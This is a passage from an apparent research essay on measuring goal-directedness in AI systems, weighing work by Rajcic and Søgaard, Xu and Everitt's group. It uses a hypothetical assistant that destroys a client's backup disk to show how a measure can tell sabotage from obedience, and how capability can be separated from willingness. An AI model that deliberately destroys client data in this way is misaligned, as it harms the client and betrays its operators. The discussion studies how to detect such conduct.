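| What the assistant does | Score for emptying volume 7 | Score for destroying the client's data |
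|---|---|---|
| Always clears volume 7 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always clears the disk with the backup | 0 | 0.69 |

The measure can therefore tell obedience from sabotage, but only if we think of both descriptions and test situations in which they come apart.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think the difficulty is more basic. They ask whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it wants to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. We can always describe a goal in more detail, and they see no general way to distinguish a system that pursues the simpler goal from one that pursues the more detailed one. They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, and that a score shows only how well a particular formal model fits the system.

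The same objection applies to methods that look for goals inside a system. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Dylan Xu and a co-author, 2024) proposes one such method, with a definition that is easier to compute, and tests it in toy environments. Making the definition easier to compute doesn't settle which description of the goal to use.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score is always relative to a description, but this doesn't make the choice of description arbitrary. If we move the backup to volume 3 and the assistant then targets that volume, "it wants to destroy the client's data" is a better description than "it wants to empty volume 7", whichever one we began with. Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion is harder to reject when no possible test could distinguish two descriptions.

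Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that distinguishes what a system is able to do from what it is willing to do. Researchers first measure the system's abilities in controlled tests, then compare its behaviour with the best it could have done with those abilities. If our assistant can't work out that two names refer to the same disk, this method wouldn't count the loss of the backup as unwillingness to protect it. If earlier tests showed that the assistant could easily have found out, the method would count its failure to check as a sign of unwillingness.
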